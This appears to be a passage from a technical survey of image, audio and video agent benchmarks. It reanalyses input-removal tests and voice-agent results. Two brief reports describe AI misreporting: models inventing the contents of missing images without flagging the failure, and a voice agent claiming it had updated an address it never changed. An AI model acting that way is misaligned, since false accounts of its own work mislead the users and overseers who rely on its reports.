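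For example, *VisualAgentBench* (2024) adapted 165 WebArena tasks for models that work from screenshots. The agent sees every page, but *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original WebArena tasks don't require it to understand pictures on those pages. An audit should therefore record separately whether the agent receives screenshots and whether the task requires it to understand pictures.

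### VisualWebArena

Koh and colleagues built VisualWebArena to test whether web agents can use the content of images. Its 910 tasks run on copies of a shop, a forum and a classified-ads site. A typical task is to find a green polo shirt when only the photo shows the colour. In about a quarter of the tasks, the user also supplies an image, such as a photo of a man in a green polo shirt with a request to add something like it to a wish list. To score the wish-list task, a second model checks whether the photo of the chosen product shows a green polo shirt.

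The 2024 tests compared agents that could read only text with agents that could see the page:

| What the agent received | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Accessibility tree | GPT-4 | 7.25% |
| Accessibility tree and captions | GPT-4 | 12.75% |
| Accessibility tree, captions and screenshot | GPT-4V | 15.05% |
| Screenshot with numbered elements, and captions | GPT-4V | 16.37% |
| Ordinary web page | People, on 230 tasks | 88.70% |

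A small captioning model wrote a description of every image on the page. Those captions added 5.5 points, and the screenshot added only another 2.3. Short captions could therefore supply much of the information GPT-4 lacked. But all of these agents failed more than four fifths of the tasks, perhaps often for reasons unrelated to images, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much a capable agent would gain from seeing the images.

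The text-only agent also completed 66 tasks, although Koh and colleagues describe all 910 as requiring visual understanding. It may have found some answers in product descriptions, or correctly reported that some tasks were impossible, as 46 of the 910 are.

By mid-2025, agents could complete over a third of the tasks in VisualWebArena, according to *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*. WebArena-Pro, a similar but more recent benchmark, has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted sites. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each completed 64.3% of the 221 tasks labelled "text/vision" (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026). That label includes tasks such as finding the fastest flight from New York to Los Angeles, which an agent can probably do from text. Kerboua and colleagues tested the effect of removing audio and video, but not the effect of removing images, so the 64.3%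 doesn't show how well the agents used images.

### Tests that combine images with search

MM-BrowseComp (2025) has 224 hand-written questions designed to require more than text to answer. *VSearcher* (2026) counts 122 that come with an image. For the other 102, the agent has to find the visual evidence while browsing, so counting only the questions with attached images would miss nearly half of the benchmark's image tasks. *VSearcher* tests its own agent on only the 122 questions with images, so its "MM-BrowseComp" score doesn't cover the full benchmark, just as a text-only GAIA score doesn't cover all of GAIA.

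*VisBrowse-Bench* (2026), which introduces a competing benchmark, objects that the key evidence in MM-BrowseComp is often a video or special file that agents can't reach with public tools. If so, some failures reflect missing access rather than poor vision.

AgentVista uses everyday photos, screenshots and diagrams. In one of its 209 tasks, the agent has to match a style of flooring across several photos, confirm which room it belongs in, look up the product and calculate the cost of covering the floor. The agent can search the web, search for images, open pages and run code, including code to crop or measure a picture. In *AgentVista*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2026) reported in March that Gemini 3 Pro did best, scoring 27.3%. The most common cause of failure in the four models they examined was misidentifying something in an image. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models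 since then.

Su and colleagues also took tools away. Gemini 3 Pro solved 57 tasks with all its tools, 55 with search but no image processing, and 38 with no tools. Many tasks therefore didn't need the tools, even though the builders had discarded any task that the older Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve without them. Because every run included the photos, these results don't show whether the tasks needed them.

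The newest of these benchmarks is VisSearch-Bench, which has 204 tasks that require agents to compare or connect several images during a search. In one type of task, the agent goes through a catalogue and lists every work that meets a visual condition. *VisSearch-Bench* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of 26.47% in November, from Kimi K3, with GPT-5.5 two tasks behind. An answer counts only if it is complete, which partly explains the low scores. On average, GPT-5.5 got about half of the individual findings right. The tests didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

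### The input-removal test

To find out whether a benchmark's tasks need their images, run the same agent on the same tasks in four ways:

1. With the original image.
2. Without the image.
3. With a caption in place of the image, written by a model that hasn't seen the question or the answer.
4. With an unrelated image of the same kind, such as a photo from another task.

A tester who removes images from a browser agent's task should keep the screenshots, since the agent may need them to operate the page, and cover only the product photos or charts with grey boxes of the same size. The agent can still learn what an image shows from its file name (`red_toyota.jpg`), or may find the picture again through an image search.

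The wording of the instructions also affects the score. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on questions about missing images. The model did worse when told that the image was missing and that it should guess than when asked the question as if the image were there. A tester who only tells the model to guess may underestimate how much of its score it can get without images. *Mirage* also found that leading models, when asked about a missing image, confidently described it more than 60% of the time, so an agent whose image upload fails may invent the image's contents and carry on without reporting the problem.

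Here is an example with invented numbers. An agent attempts 200 shopping tasks, all of which come with photos.

| Run | Tasks passed | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original image | 120 | 60% |
| No image | 84 | 42% |
| Caption | 108 | 54% |
| Unrelated image | 80 | 40% |

The image adds 18 points (60 − 42), so the score without it is still 70% of the original. Captions recover 12 of those points (54 − 42), and the other 6 (60 − 54) come from something the captions left out.

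The unrelated image lowers the score by 2 points compared with no image (from 42% to 40%), because a wrong picture sometimes misleads the agent. A small drop like this is normal. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions and found that corrupted images lowered scores by an average of 1.93 points more than missing images did. If the agent had scored 60% with unrelated photos too, it would evidently not have been using what they showed.

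The totals don't show which tasks changed, so the tester should also compare the runs task by task. Suppose, of the 120 tasks the agent passed with the image, it also passes 80 without it. For those tasks, the image is present but avoidable. Another 26 pass once the agent has a caption, so a text version is enough. The remaining 14 are candidates for "needed as native input", though a better caption might be enough for some of them. The benchmark's other 80 tasks remain unclassified because the agent failed them even with the image.

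Agents' results also vary from run to run, so a few changes may be due to chance. Repeating each run several times with the same input shows how many changes to expect from chance alone.

In this invented benchmark, a model that can't process images could score 42%. A new model that raised the score from 60% to 66% might have better vision, or it might just be better at using the shop's filters.

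### Removal tests on search agents

Wu and colleagues ran a partial version of the test on VisSearch-Bench. They always let the agent see the images that came with the task, and changed only what it could see of the images it found online. In the text setting, the agent could search for and read web pages but could not search for images. In the caption setting, it could also search for images, and the same model described each result in a separate step.

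| Model | Text | Captions | Images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5.88% | 6.37% | 7.35% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 8.33% | 14.71% | 15.69% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12.25% | 19.12% | 22.55% |

The two stronger models kept a little over half of their score in the text setting. Some of the drop may come from losing image search, which can return a name or a web page as well as a picture.

The gap between captions and images is less certain. With captions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed 20 tasks that it had passed with images, but it passed 13 that it had failed. If the two settings were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time. In the text setting, the model failed 26 tasks that it had passed with images and passed 5 that it had failed, a split that would almost never occur by chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that captions may sometimes help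 by giving the agent less visual information to organise.

*Vision-DeepResearch Benchmark* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six benchmarks by replacing the task's own image with a caption. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with text search available in both settings.

| Benchmark | Image | Caption | Share of score kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SimpleVQA | 67.3 | 54.7 | 81% |
| LiveVQA | 72.7 | 56.0 | 77% |
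| FVQA | 69.3 | 43.0 | 62% |
| BrowseComp-VL | 49.9 | 43.9 | 88% |
| MMSearch | 57.3 | 33.3 | 58% |
| VDR-Bench | 5.4 | 5.2 | 96% |

BrowseComp-VL seems to require little from its images beyond what a caption supplies, whereas scores on MMSearch fall by over 40% without the images. VDR-Bench, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in the same paper, shows why the percentage of a score that a model keeps should be read alongside the raw scores. Gemini kept 96% of its score on VDR-Bench because it could hardly answer anything in either setting. It reached 30.0% when it could search with cropped parts of the image and had to do so repeatedly.

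A task can need its image and still test little visual reasoning. On MMSearch, adding reverse image search, which finds web pages containing the same picture, raised Gemini's score from 57.3 to 69.6. *VisBrowse-Bench* criticises MMSearch because an agent can get the picture's meaning from this kind of search and then have only a text task left. The input-removal test would correctly mark the image as needed, so a tester who wants to measure the agent's own vision should also run the tasks without reverse image search.

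### Removal tests on question answering

Most published removal tests use benchmarks in which a model answers a question about an image without browsing or operating anything. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six such benchmarks, two of them based on video. Without the images or video, the models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy.

Multiple-choice questions inflate that kind of figure because a model can guess. A fairer measure subtracts the score expected from random guessing:

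share kept above chance = (score without image − chance) / (score with image − chance)

*VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, reports an average score of 51.47% without images, 21.27 points lower than with them. Chance is 25.92%. Without images, the models kept 71% of their raw score but only 55% of their score above chance, which is still a lot for questions that are supposed to depend on images.

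Tests on MMMU, a set of university-level questions, give similar raw results. In Yuan, Ruan and colleagues' *MMGist* (2026), five smaller models averaged 51.2% without the images. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without them. As a stricter check, it recommends training a text-only model on part of the test's text and seeing how well it answers the rest. On VSI-Bench, this training raised the score of a model that couldn't see the images by 17.9 points, so many answers could be guessed from the wording of the questions.

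Researchers disagree about how many questions to discard. Yuan and colleagues removed 40.7% of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks because models could often answer them from text. Asadi and colleagues removed about three quarters of the questions in three benchmarks by discarding every question that any of three models got right without the image. This rule also discards questions that a model got right by luck. On questions with five options, it would remove 49% even if all three models guessed at random (1 − 0.8³). Yuan and colleagues' rule is more cautious because it averages eight answers from each of five models.

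The two groups also reached different conclusions about rankings. When Yuan and colleagues removed those questions, along with very easy and faulty ones, the order of 27 models barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order). Asadi and colleagues found that the order of three leading models changed on two of the three benchmarks. Both results are plausible, because removing questions can easily reverse a gap of two points between models but is unlikely to reverse a gap of 40. A benchmark with many questions that can be answered without the images may therefore rank models quite well while greatly overstating their visual ability.

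The 70% to 80% figure shouldn't be applied to agent benchmarks such as AgentVista. Agents usually have to produce an answer or change a website, so guessing helps them less, but they can look things up, which the models in these tests couldn't do. *SMMBench* (2026) falls between the two kinds of test. It tests an agent's memory by giving a model stored conversations, documents and images, but the model only answers questions. Removing the text hurt performance most, and captions preserved much, but not all, of what the images contributed.

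### When captions are a fair substitute

A developer can reasonably argue that an agent doesn't need to see a picture if a caption lets it finish the job, provided the deployed agent also works that way. The agent in *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, for example, converts PDFs and slides to formatted text before reading them, although it uses screenshots to browse. Captions can also work well. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, a text-only research model with captions and text search scored 44.4 on BrowseComp-VL, not far below the 49.9 that Gemini 2.5 Pro got with the images. For a product that relies on captions, the run with captions is the main result and the run with native images is secondary.

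The captioning model is part of the scaffold, so the argument fails if the product uses a different captioning model from the one in the test, or none. It also fails if someone uses the score as evidence that the main model can see. The same limits apply when transcripts replace sound.

Even with the right captioning model, a caption may leave out details the task needs. For the wish-list task in VisualWebArena, the caption "a man standing in a kitchen" would be accurate but useless. AgentVista's flooring task is even harder, because two different floors could both be described as "light wood". An agent can avoid part of this problem if it can send the picture back with a specific question, such as what the man is wearing. The benchmark should allow such follow-up questions only if the deployed agent can ask them too.

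## Audio and video

Agents encounter sound and video in four situations, and each needs its own kind of test.

Some tasks come with a recording, such as a voicemail or a filmed lecture. These include some GAIA questions and every task in OmniGAIA. *VideoWebArena* (Jang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives web agents videos along with tasks on copied websites.

Some GAIA and MM-BrowseComp questions probably require the agent to find a video before it can watch it. When the agent gets such a question wrong, the score doesn't show whether it failed to find the video, couldn't open it or misunderstood it.

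A device may also play sounds or show motion while the agent is using it, as when an alarm rings or a button appears for a few seconds. *OmniGUI* (Henry, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with recordings from Android phones.

Finally, the user may speak to the agent, which then has to listen, act and reply at the speed of conversation. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated customer-service calls.

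### What transcripts and sampled frames lose

An ordinary transcript records little besides the words. "Great, another delay" can read as praise if the reader can't hear the sarcasm. If several people are discussing who will pay for dinner, the reader needs the speaker's name to know who said "I'll get it". A transcript without timestamps doesn't show a long pause before "yes", and it may omit sounds such as a smoke alarm.

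"Transcribed" can mean very different things, because some conversions keep more of the audio than others. To build OmniGAIA, Li and colleagues used speech recognition with time stamps, software that separates speakers, and detectors for other sounds. Even that record would miss sarcasm unless it included labels for tone.

A model that receives the audio itself may not use cues in how somebody speaks. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) found that models performed unevenly on tasks that depend on these cues. It also found that real accents, emotion and noise caused transcription failures that tests on clean speech don't reveal. An agent tested on studio recordings may get much worse transcripts in real use.

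Video also has to be converted if the model accepts only still images. In one of their set-ups, Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o one frame per second, up to 60 frames, and a transcript of the sound. Their longest video lasts 10 minutes 41 seconds. Sixty frames spread evenly over it would be almost 11 seconds apart, so an error message that stayed on screen for one second would have only about a 9% chance of appearing in a frame.

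Sampling also separates pictures from the words spoken with them. If a presenter points at a menu and says "choose this one", the agent needs the frame from that moment, and a separate transcript doesn't show which frame that is. Sampling can lose motion too, since a single frame of a half-open door doesn't show whether it is opening or closing.

Giving GPT-4o more frames didn't improve its accuracy. It answered 45.8% of questions about the videos correctly with 30 frames, 43.5% with 60 and 45.8% with 100. Li and colleagues trained an agent, OmniAtlas, that can instead request the video between a chosen start and end time and watch it without heavy sampling, though it first has to work out where to look.

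### How OmniGAIA's questions are built

OmniGAIA, released in February 2026, has 360 tasks in nine subject areas. Some include a video with its sound, and others an image and a separate audio clip. The videos last up to 39 minutes and the audio clips up to 11. The agent can search the web, open pages and run code, and a language model judges whether the agent's final answer matches the correct one.

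Li and colleagues built the questions largely automatically. Gemini 3 Flash first described the media in detail, including speech, background sounds, objects and printed text. DeepSeek-V3.2 then turned those descriptions into event graphs, which show how people, things and events are related. It extended each graph by searching the web and looking for related media, then wrote questions that require following a path through the graph.

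In an invented example, a travel video shows a boat passing under a bridge while the guide mentions the year a nearby museum opened. The graph links the bridge, the museum and the year, and a web search adds the bridge's opening date. A direct question would name the bridge and ask how many years separate the two openings. To make it harder, the model replaces the bridge's name with "the structure that the boat passes under". The agent then has to recognise the bridge, hear the museum's opening year, look up the bridge's opening date and subtract.

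DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro then screened the questions. They rejected any that were unclear, had more than one correct answer, or seemed answerable from one modality or without tools. Three graduate-level reviewers checked the rest against the original media.

This screening relies on judgement, so it is weaker evidence than an input-removal test. A question may seem to need a picture when a good search would find the answer without it. The process may also favour Gemini models somewhat, because details that Gemini 3 Flash didn't notice were unlikely to become questions.

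### OmniGAIA's results

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.7% | 61.9% | 38.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.2% | 46.9% | 37.2% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.8% | 26.9% | 21.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 19.7% | 10.6% | 9.0% | 13.3% |

These scores date from February 2026. Google has released newer Gemini models since, so 62.5% probably understates what the best current models can do.

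Li and colleagues also classified the errors. One run can contain several kinds of error, so the columns below don't add up to 100%. The percentages appear to be shares of all 360 tasks, because each one works out to a whole number of tasks.

| Error | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ineffective tool use | 35.3% | 81.1% |
| Faulty reasoning | 15.8% | 79.7% |
| Misperceived image or video | 15.3% | 31.7% |
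| Misperceived audio | 14.4% | 33.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro failed 135 tasks and used tools ineffectively in 127 of them, so poor searching probably contributed to nearly all of its failures. Qwen3-Omni averaged only 0.2 tool calls per task, so it usually answered without looking anything up. Its 13.3% score is therefore weak evidence of how well it processes audio and video.

The results of further training support this reading. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni on successful runs and corrected mistakes, which raised its score to 20.8%. Ineffective tool use fell from 81.1% to 59.4%, but audio errors fell only from 33.9% to 31.9%. Most of the improvement evidently came from better tool use.

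### Native input compared with perception tools

Li and colleagues also tested whether an agent needs to receive the media directly. They withheld the sound, the pictures or both from the main model, and let it call a second model that could process what was missing. In the results below, the same model always fills both roles.

| What the main model received | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini's tool calls per task | Qwen3-Omni |
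|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All media | 51.7% | 4.4 | 13.3% |
| Images and video, with audio through a tool | 50.0% | 7.6 | 15.8% |
| Audio, with images and video through a tool | 43.3% | 6.8 | 12.2% |
| No media, with both through tools | 46.4% | 9.4 | 15.0% |

Gemini lost 1.7 points (six tasks) without direct access to the sound, which could be chance, and 8.4 points (30 tasks) without direct access to the pictures. On the four-degree scale, most of OmniGAIA's audio therefore seems usable after conversion to text. That conclusion depends on a very good converter, which the agent could call more than once. A single transcript made in advance might not work as well.

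Li and colleagues conclude that capable agents should receive media natively by default. Their results support this for pictures, and agents with native input also made fewer tool calls, but the evidence for sound is weak. They note that the tools lowered Qwen3-Omni's score on hard tasks. The largest drop, from 9.0% to 3.9%, is a difference of about four tasks.

### VideoWebArena

VideoWebArena has 2,021 tasks and 74 videos, which run for almost four hours in total. The videos are tutorials that show how to do something on the websites from WebArena and VisualWebArena, such as leaving a comment on a forum.

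In 400 of the tasks, the agent needs a fact from the video. In one, it must assign a colleague the critical-priority issue that appeared earliest in the video. The benchmark also tests separately whether the agent can name that issue, so a tester can tell whether the agent misunderstood the video or understood it and then failed on the website.

In 2024, GPT-4o given 30 frames per video answered 45.8% of the questions about the videos but completed only 11.0% of the tasks. The best task result was 13.3%, from a version of GPT-4o that received only a written summary of each video. People completed 73.9% of the tasks. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current agents, but testing video understanding separately from task completion is still a good method.

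The other 1,621 tasks come from the two earlier benchmarks, with a video tutorial added. People completed 82.6% of a sample of the WebArena tasks without the tutorial and 93.1% with it, and the tutorial roughly halved the number of steps they took. The video is therefore helpful but not required in about four fifths of VideoWebArena's 2,021 tasks, and counting them all as needing video would overstate the benchmark's video coverage fivefold.

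The tutorials didn't help GPT-4o. On the WebArena tasks, its success rate fell from 14.9% without a tutorial to 9.9% with a tutorial's video frames and transcript. Some agents became distracted from their instructions, for example by trying to click an element by name when they had to use its number.

### Sound and motion on a phone

For OmniGUI, ten experienced Android users recorded 709 short tasks in 29 apps on physical phones. At each of the 2,579 steps in these recordings, the model receives a screenshot, the person's earlier actions, and the video and sound since the last action. It predicts what the person did next. A predicted tap counts as correct if it lands on the element the person tapped.

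Annotators first decided whether each screenshot alone was enough to determine the next action. They then watched the video and listened to the sound. Henry and colleagues labelled a task "AV-Critical" if at least one step depended on the video or sound, and "AV-Present" if these were only background. A middle group covered tasks in which the video or sound helped but wasn't essential.

Gemini 3 Pro predicted 63.6% of steps correctly and got every step right in 33.4% of tasks, according to the results table, but the paper's text gives 66.4% and 33.1%. Henry and colleagues also removed the sound and video. The table below gives the share of tasks in which Gemini 3 Pro got every step right.

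| Input | AV-Critical tasks | AV-Present tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Screenshots, video and audio | 33.2% | 33.0% |
| No audio | 28.7% | 36.2% |
| No video | 16.0% | 35.1% |
| Screenshots only | 17.2% | 37.8% |

Removing both audio and video roughly halved the score on the tasks labelled critical and didn't lower it on the others, so the labels are broadly right. Video mattered much more than sound, which made a difference of only about ten tasks. The model still completed 17.2% of the critical tasks from screenshots, so it could evidently guess some actions that were supposed to depend on sound or motion.

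Irrelevant media can also make an agent less accurate. On the AV-Present tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted 39.3% of steps correctly when given every input and 48.3% when given only screenshots. An agent that always records the phone's sound and screen might therefore do worse at ordinary tasks, at least if it uses a weaker model.

OmniGUI compares an agent's predictions with human demonstrations, so it has the same limits as other benchmarks that use recorded screens. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that it can't test whether an agent recovers from its own errors.

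Another limit of OmniGUI's recordings is that they can show whether a model recognises the right moment to act, but not whether it can act in time. In one task, the agent has to tap "Share" when the narrator of a video pauses. The benchmark presents the recording in segments, and the model chooses whether to wait or tap at the end of each one. A model that takes five seconds to decide gets the same mark as one that decides at once, but on a real phone the narrator would be talking again by then.

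### The same tasks by text and by voice

Ray and colleagues took 278 customer-service tasks from the text benchmark τ²-bench and turned the typed messages into phone calls, keeping the same tools, company rules and databases. In one task, a customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. The scorer checks whether the database has the right changes at the end, and a language model checks whether the agent gave the customer the required information.

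GPT-4.1 writes the caller's words, and a speech synthesiser reads them aloud. The software exchanges sound in slices of a fifth of a second, so the caller and agent can talk at the same time. The clean setting has no background noise, and its callers have American accents and never interrupt. The realistic setting adds varied accents, noise, dropped sound and interruptions.

| Agent and setting | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Average |
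|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, text | 81% | 83% | 90% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1, text | 76% | 53% | 34% | 54% |
| xAI, clean voice | 48% | 46% | 58% | 51% |
| OpenAI, clean voice | 71% | 48% | 28% | 49% |
| Google, clean voice | 45% | 28% | 20% | 31% |
| xAI, realistic voice | 39% | 36% | 40% | 38% |
| OpenAI, realistic voice | 45% | 40% | 21% | 35% |
| Google, realistic voice | 30% | 30% | 18% | 26% |

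Even on a clean line, the best voice agent scored 34 points less than GPT-5 did in text. Sound alone may not explain the gap, because the text and voice agents used different models. GPT-5 reasons at length before it replies. GPT-4.1 doesn't, and it scored only three points more than the best voice agent, so a lack of reasoning could explain much of the gap.

A fairer comparison would give one model the same tasks twice, once as text and once as speech that other software transcribes. Sierra, the company that developed the benchmark, lists this comparison as future work in a later post, *𝜏-voice*.

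The drop from clean to realistic calls is better evidence about the effect of sound, because each agent is the same in both. Ray and colleagues separated the causes of the drop by adding them one at a time to the 114 retail tasks.

| Setting | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
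| With interruptions and other turn-taking | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| All three | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Accents lowered scores the most on average, but nearly all of the drop was in OpenAI's and xAI's agents. Turn-taking lowered the scores of Google's and OpenAI's agents. The score of xAI's agent rose by four points, but on 114 tasks that is probably chance. The accents came from synthetic voices, so Ray and colleagues treat the accent result as indicative. Establishing how well each system serves people with a given accent would require recordings of real speakers.

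The turn-taking setting mixes interruptions with coughs, words like "mm-hmm" and remarks to other people. The agent has to stop for an interruption but keep talking through a cough. OpenAI's agent answered every caller but ignored only 6% of the sounds and remarks it should have. xAI's agent ignored 57% but cut callers off in the equivalent of 84% of their turns.

### How mishearing and delay cause failures

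In the 91 failed calls that Ray and colleagues examined, agents often failed at the start, when they had to confirm the caller's identity. They misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them out, and without the right account they couldn't do anything else. Even an agent that hears each character correctly 99% of the time would get a 20-character email address right only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

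Newer systems may still have this weakness. *What does it mean for a speech-to-speech model to understand a caller?*, a test by the voice-agent vendor Parloa, found that OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 came within about three percentage points of dedicated transcription systems on ordinary English and German speech, but this result did not hold when the details had to be exact.

Among tasks that agents could usually do by text but not by voice on a clean line, the agent's faulty logic caused 13 of the 43 failures, its transcription errors caused ten, and the simulated caller's mistakes caused nine. In one call, an agent said it had updated an address but had not called the function to do so.

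The effect of delay is harder to isolate. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) describe older voice systems in which a small model guessed when the user had finished speaking. The agent cut the user off if the guess came too early and seemed slow if it came too late. A voice agent also has little time to reason before a silence becomes awkward, while a text agent can take as long as it needs.

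τ-Voice measures reaction times, which averaged about a second, but it barely penalises delay. The simulated caller is more patient than most people, and every tool returns its result at once. An agent that left real customers waiting might still get a good score.

### Voice scores in 2026

Voice agents have improved quickly. According to Sierra, the best score on τ-Voice rose from 30% for a model released in August 2025 to 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. Sierra credits the last 29 points of that rise to a voice model that can reason. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a later Sierra score of 84.7% for GPT-Live-1 on English tasks.

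That is close to GPT-5's 85% by text, but it doesn't show that voice has caught up, because text models have improved too and the test conditions differ. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, publishes separate results in its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. The Chinese version includes a note that GPT-Live-1 gets extra instructions and a different caller setting from the other models. The firm's results can also differ greatly from Sierra's. Its τ-Voice score for Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 was 52.1% (*OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*), 15 points below Sierra's.

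GPT-Live-1 also works differently from the agents that Ray and colleagues tested. It listens and speaks, but it can pass reasoning and tool calls to a text model such as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). A score for this pair therefore measures the two models together, and the one that changes the booking may work entirely from text.

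Converting speech entirely to text can also work well. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* includes "cascaded" systems, which transcribe the user's speech, send the text to a language model and read its reply aloud. In one version of the results, a cascaded system from ElevenLabs had a task success rate of 90.5% and GPT-Realtime-2, which processes speech directly, had 89.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. A transcript therefore seems to be enough to complete the task in many service calls.

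Completing a task and holding a pleasant conversation are different abilities. The agent ranked first overall on that leaderboard, a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, completed only 74.6% of its tasks. On Full Duplex Bench, which tests turn-taking, the five best systems score between 97.0% and 98.9%. Those scores are too close to distinguish the systems any longer, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether they can complete a task such as changing a flight.

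### Calls that change while the agent works

Joi-Bench-Task tests how agents handle users who change their minds. The user might make five requests, then cancel one or add another while the agent's tools are still running. Of the five commercial agents He and colleagues tested, the best reported all the required results in only 55% of cases with such changes.

In another group of tasks, the user interrupts while the agent is reading out its results, to request a pause or ask a question. Four of the five agents then left out at least 23% of the information on average. An agent can find all the right answers and still leave some out because it loses track of which ones it has already read. Each type of change has only 20 cases, so small differences between agents mean little.

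*DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tests five voice agents in six settings. Five are phone calls to businesses such as banks and insurers. In the sixth, the agent guides a simulated pedestrian through a city. The pedestrian can keep walking during a silence, so "turn left" may be wrong by the time the agent has said it. The agent also has to work out which way the pedestrian is facing.

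The best agent, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, completed 49.0% of the tasks. One agent's success rate ranged from 20.0% to 67.4% depending on the setting, so a score from retail calls is a poor guide to how the same agent would handle insurance claims. Bhosale and colleagues point out that an agent that does nothing gets a nearly perfect score for ignoring distractions. Scores for conversational manners are therefore meaningful only alongside a score for task completion.

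### Why there are few audio and video benchmarks

Benchmarks now cover live speech better than they used to. He et al. compare their benchmark with 11 earlier ones for voice agents, six of which test whether the agent can carry out tasks. Voice agents are clearly in demand, as more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live*. Tests that combine recordings or video with real actions are much rarer.

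Long recordings take a lot of computing power to process, especially if the agent receives them again at every step. In VideoWebArena, GPT-4o received 60 video frames at each step and took an average of 13 steps per task, for a total of about 780 frames per task. Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on only some of the tasks because their computing power was limited.

Speech is cheaper, and OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* gives a price of $0.05 a minute, excluding the text model and its tools. At that price, 350 hours of conversation, about the amount in DuplexWorld, would cost $1,050. Time can be a bigger problem because GPT-Live-1 needs sound at normal speed, so He and colleagues couldn't pause the simulation as they did for the other agents. Their 140 conversations can last up to eight minutes each, so running them one after another could take almost 19 hours.

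Rights to the recordings are probably another obstacle. A video benchmark usually has to distribute its clips or link to copies that may disappear, whereas a text benchmark can ask about a film without including it. Recordings of real people also raise privacy concerns. Jang and colleagues got around these problems by making their own tutorials, Li and colleagues by using existing collections of media, and Ray and colleagues by using synthetic voices. Each solution narrows the test, since a tidy tutorial or a synthetic accent differs from what an agent would encounter in real use.

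The last reason is that many models can't accept the required inputs. Jang and colleagues noted in 2024 that most models accepted only text and images. Henry and colleagues left GPT-4o out of OmniGUI because its standard interface didn't accept the required mix of sound and video, and its voice interface was built for live conversation. All the commercial models in OmniGAIA's main results are versions of Gemini. Even GPT-Live-1 is listed as accepting only audio and text, not video. Requiring native sound and video therefore excludes many of the models that people want to compare. If a benchmark allows the inputs to be converted, its results depend partly on the converter.

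## Whether ability in one channel predicts ability in another

If agents that do well on Android do about as well on an iPhone, a benchmark loses little by having no iPhone tasks. Otherwise, it may miss a serious weakness. The evidence suggests that results in one channel predict fairly well which models will do best in another, but predict poorly how often those models will succeed there.

### The case that ability carries over

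Much of an agent's work is the same in every channel. To put a birthday party in a calendar, the agent has to understand the request, work out the date, remember the details and check that the event was saved, whether it calls a function or taps a screen. Most of the failures that Dong and colleagues traced began in planning or checking, not in carrying out actions. A model that gets better at planning should therefore do better in most channels.

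Benchmark results fit this picture. Epoch AI compared the order in which different benchmarks rank models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median across all pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch AI gives the last two figures the other way round in one place, but they are close either way.)

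The correlations probably overstate how much ability carries over between channels. Epoch AI's categories are maths, coding, reasoning and "other", so a high correlation between two categories may only show that models good at maths are also good at code. Some pairs of benchmarks share as few as five models. Release dates can also raise the correlations, because a 2019 model will rank below a 2025 model on almost any test, so a benchmark that includes both will correlate with nearly any other. Predicting which of two models released this autumn will be better at phone tasks is harder and more useful.

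### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Because scores rise and fall together, Epoch AI can merge them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method resembles the way exam boards compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives every model a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

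A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 150 should get 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

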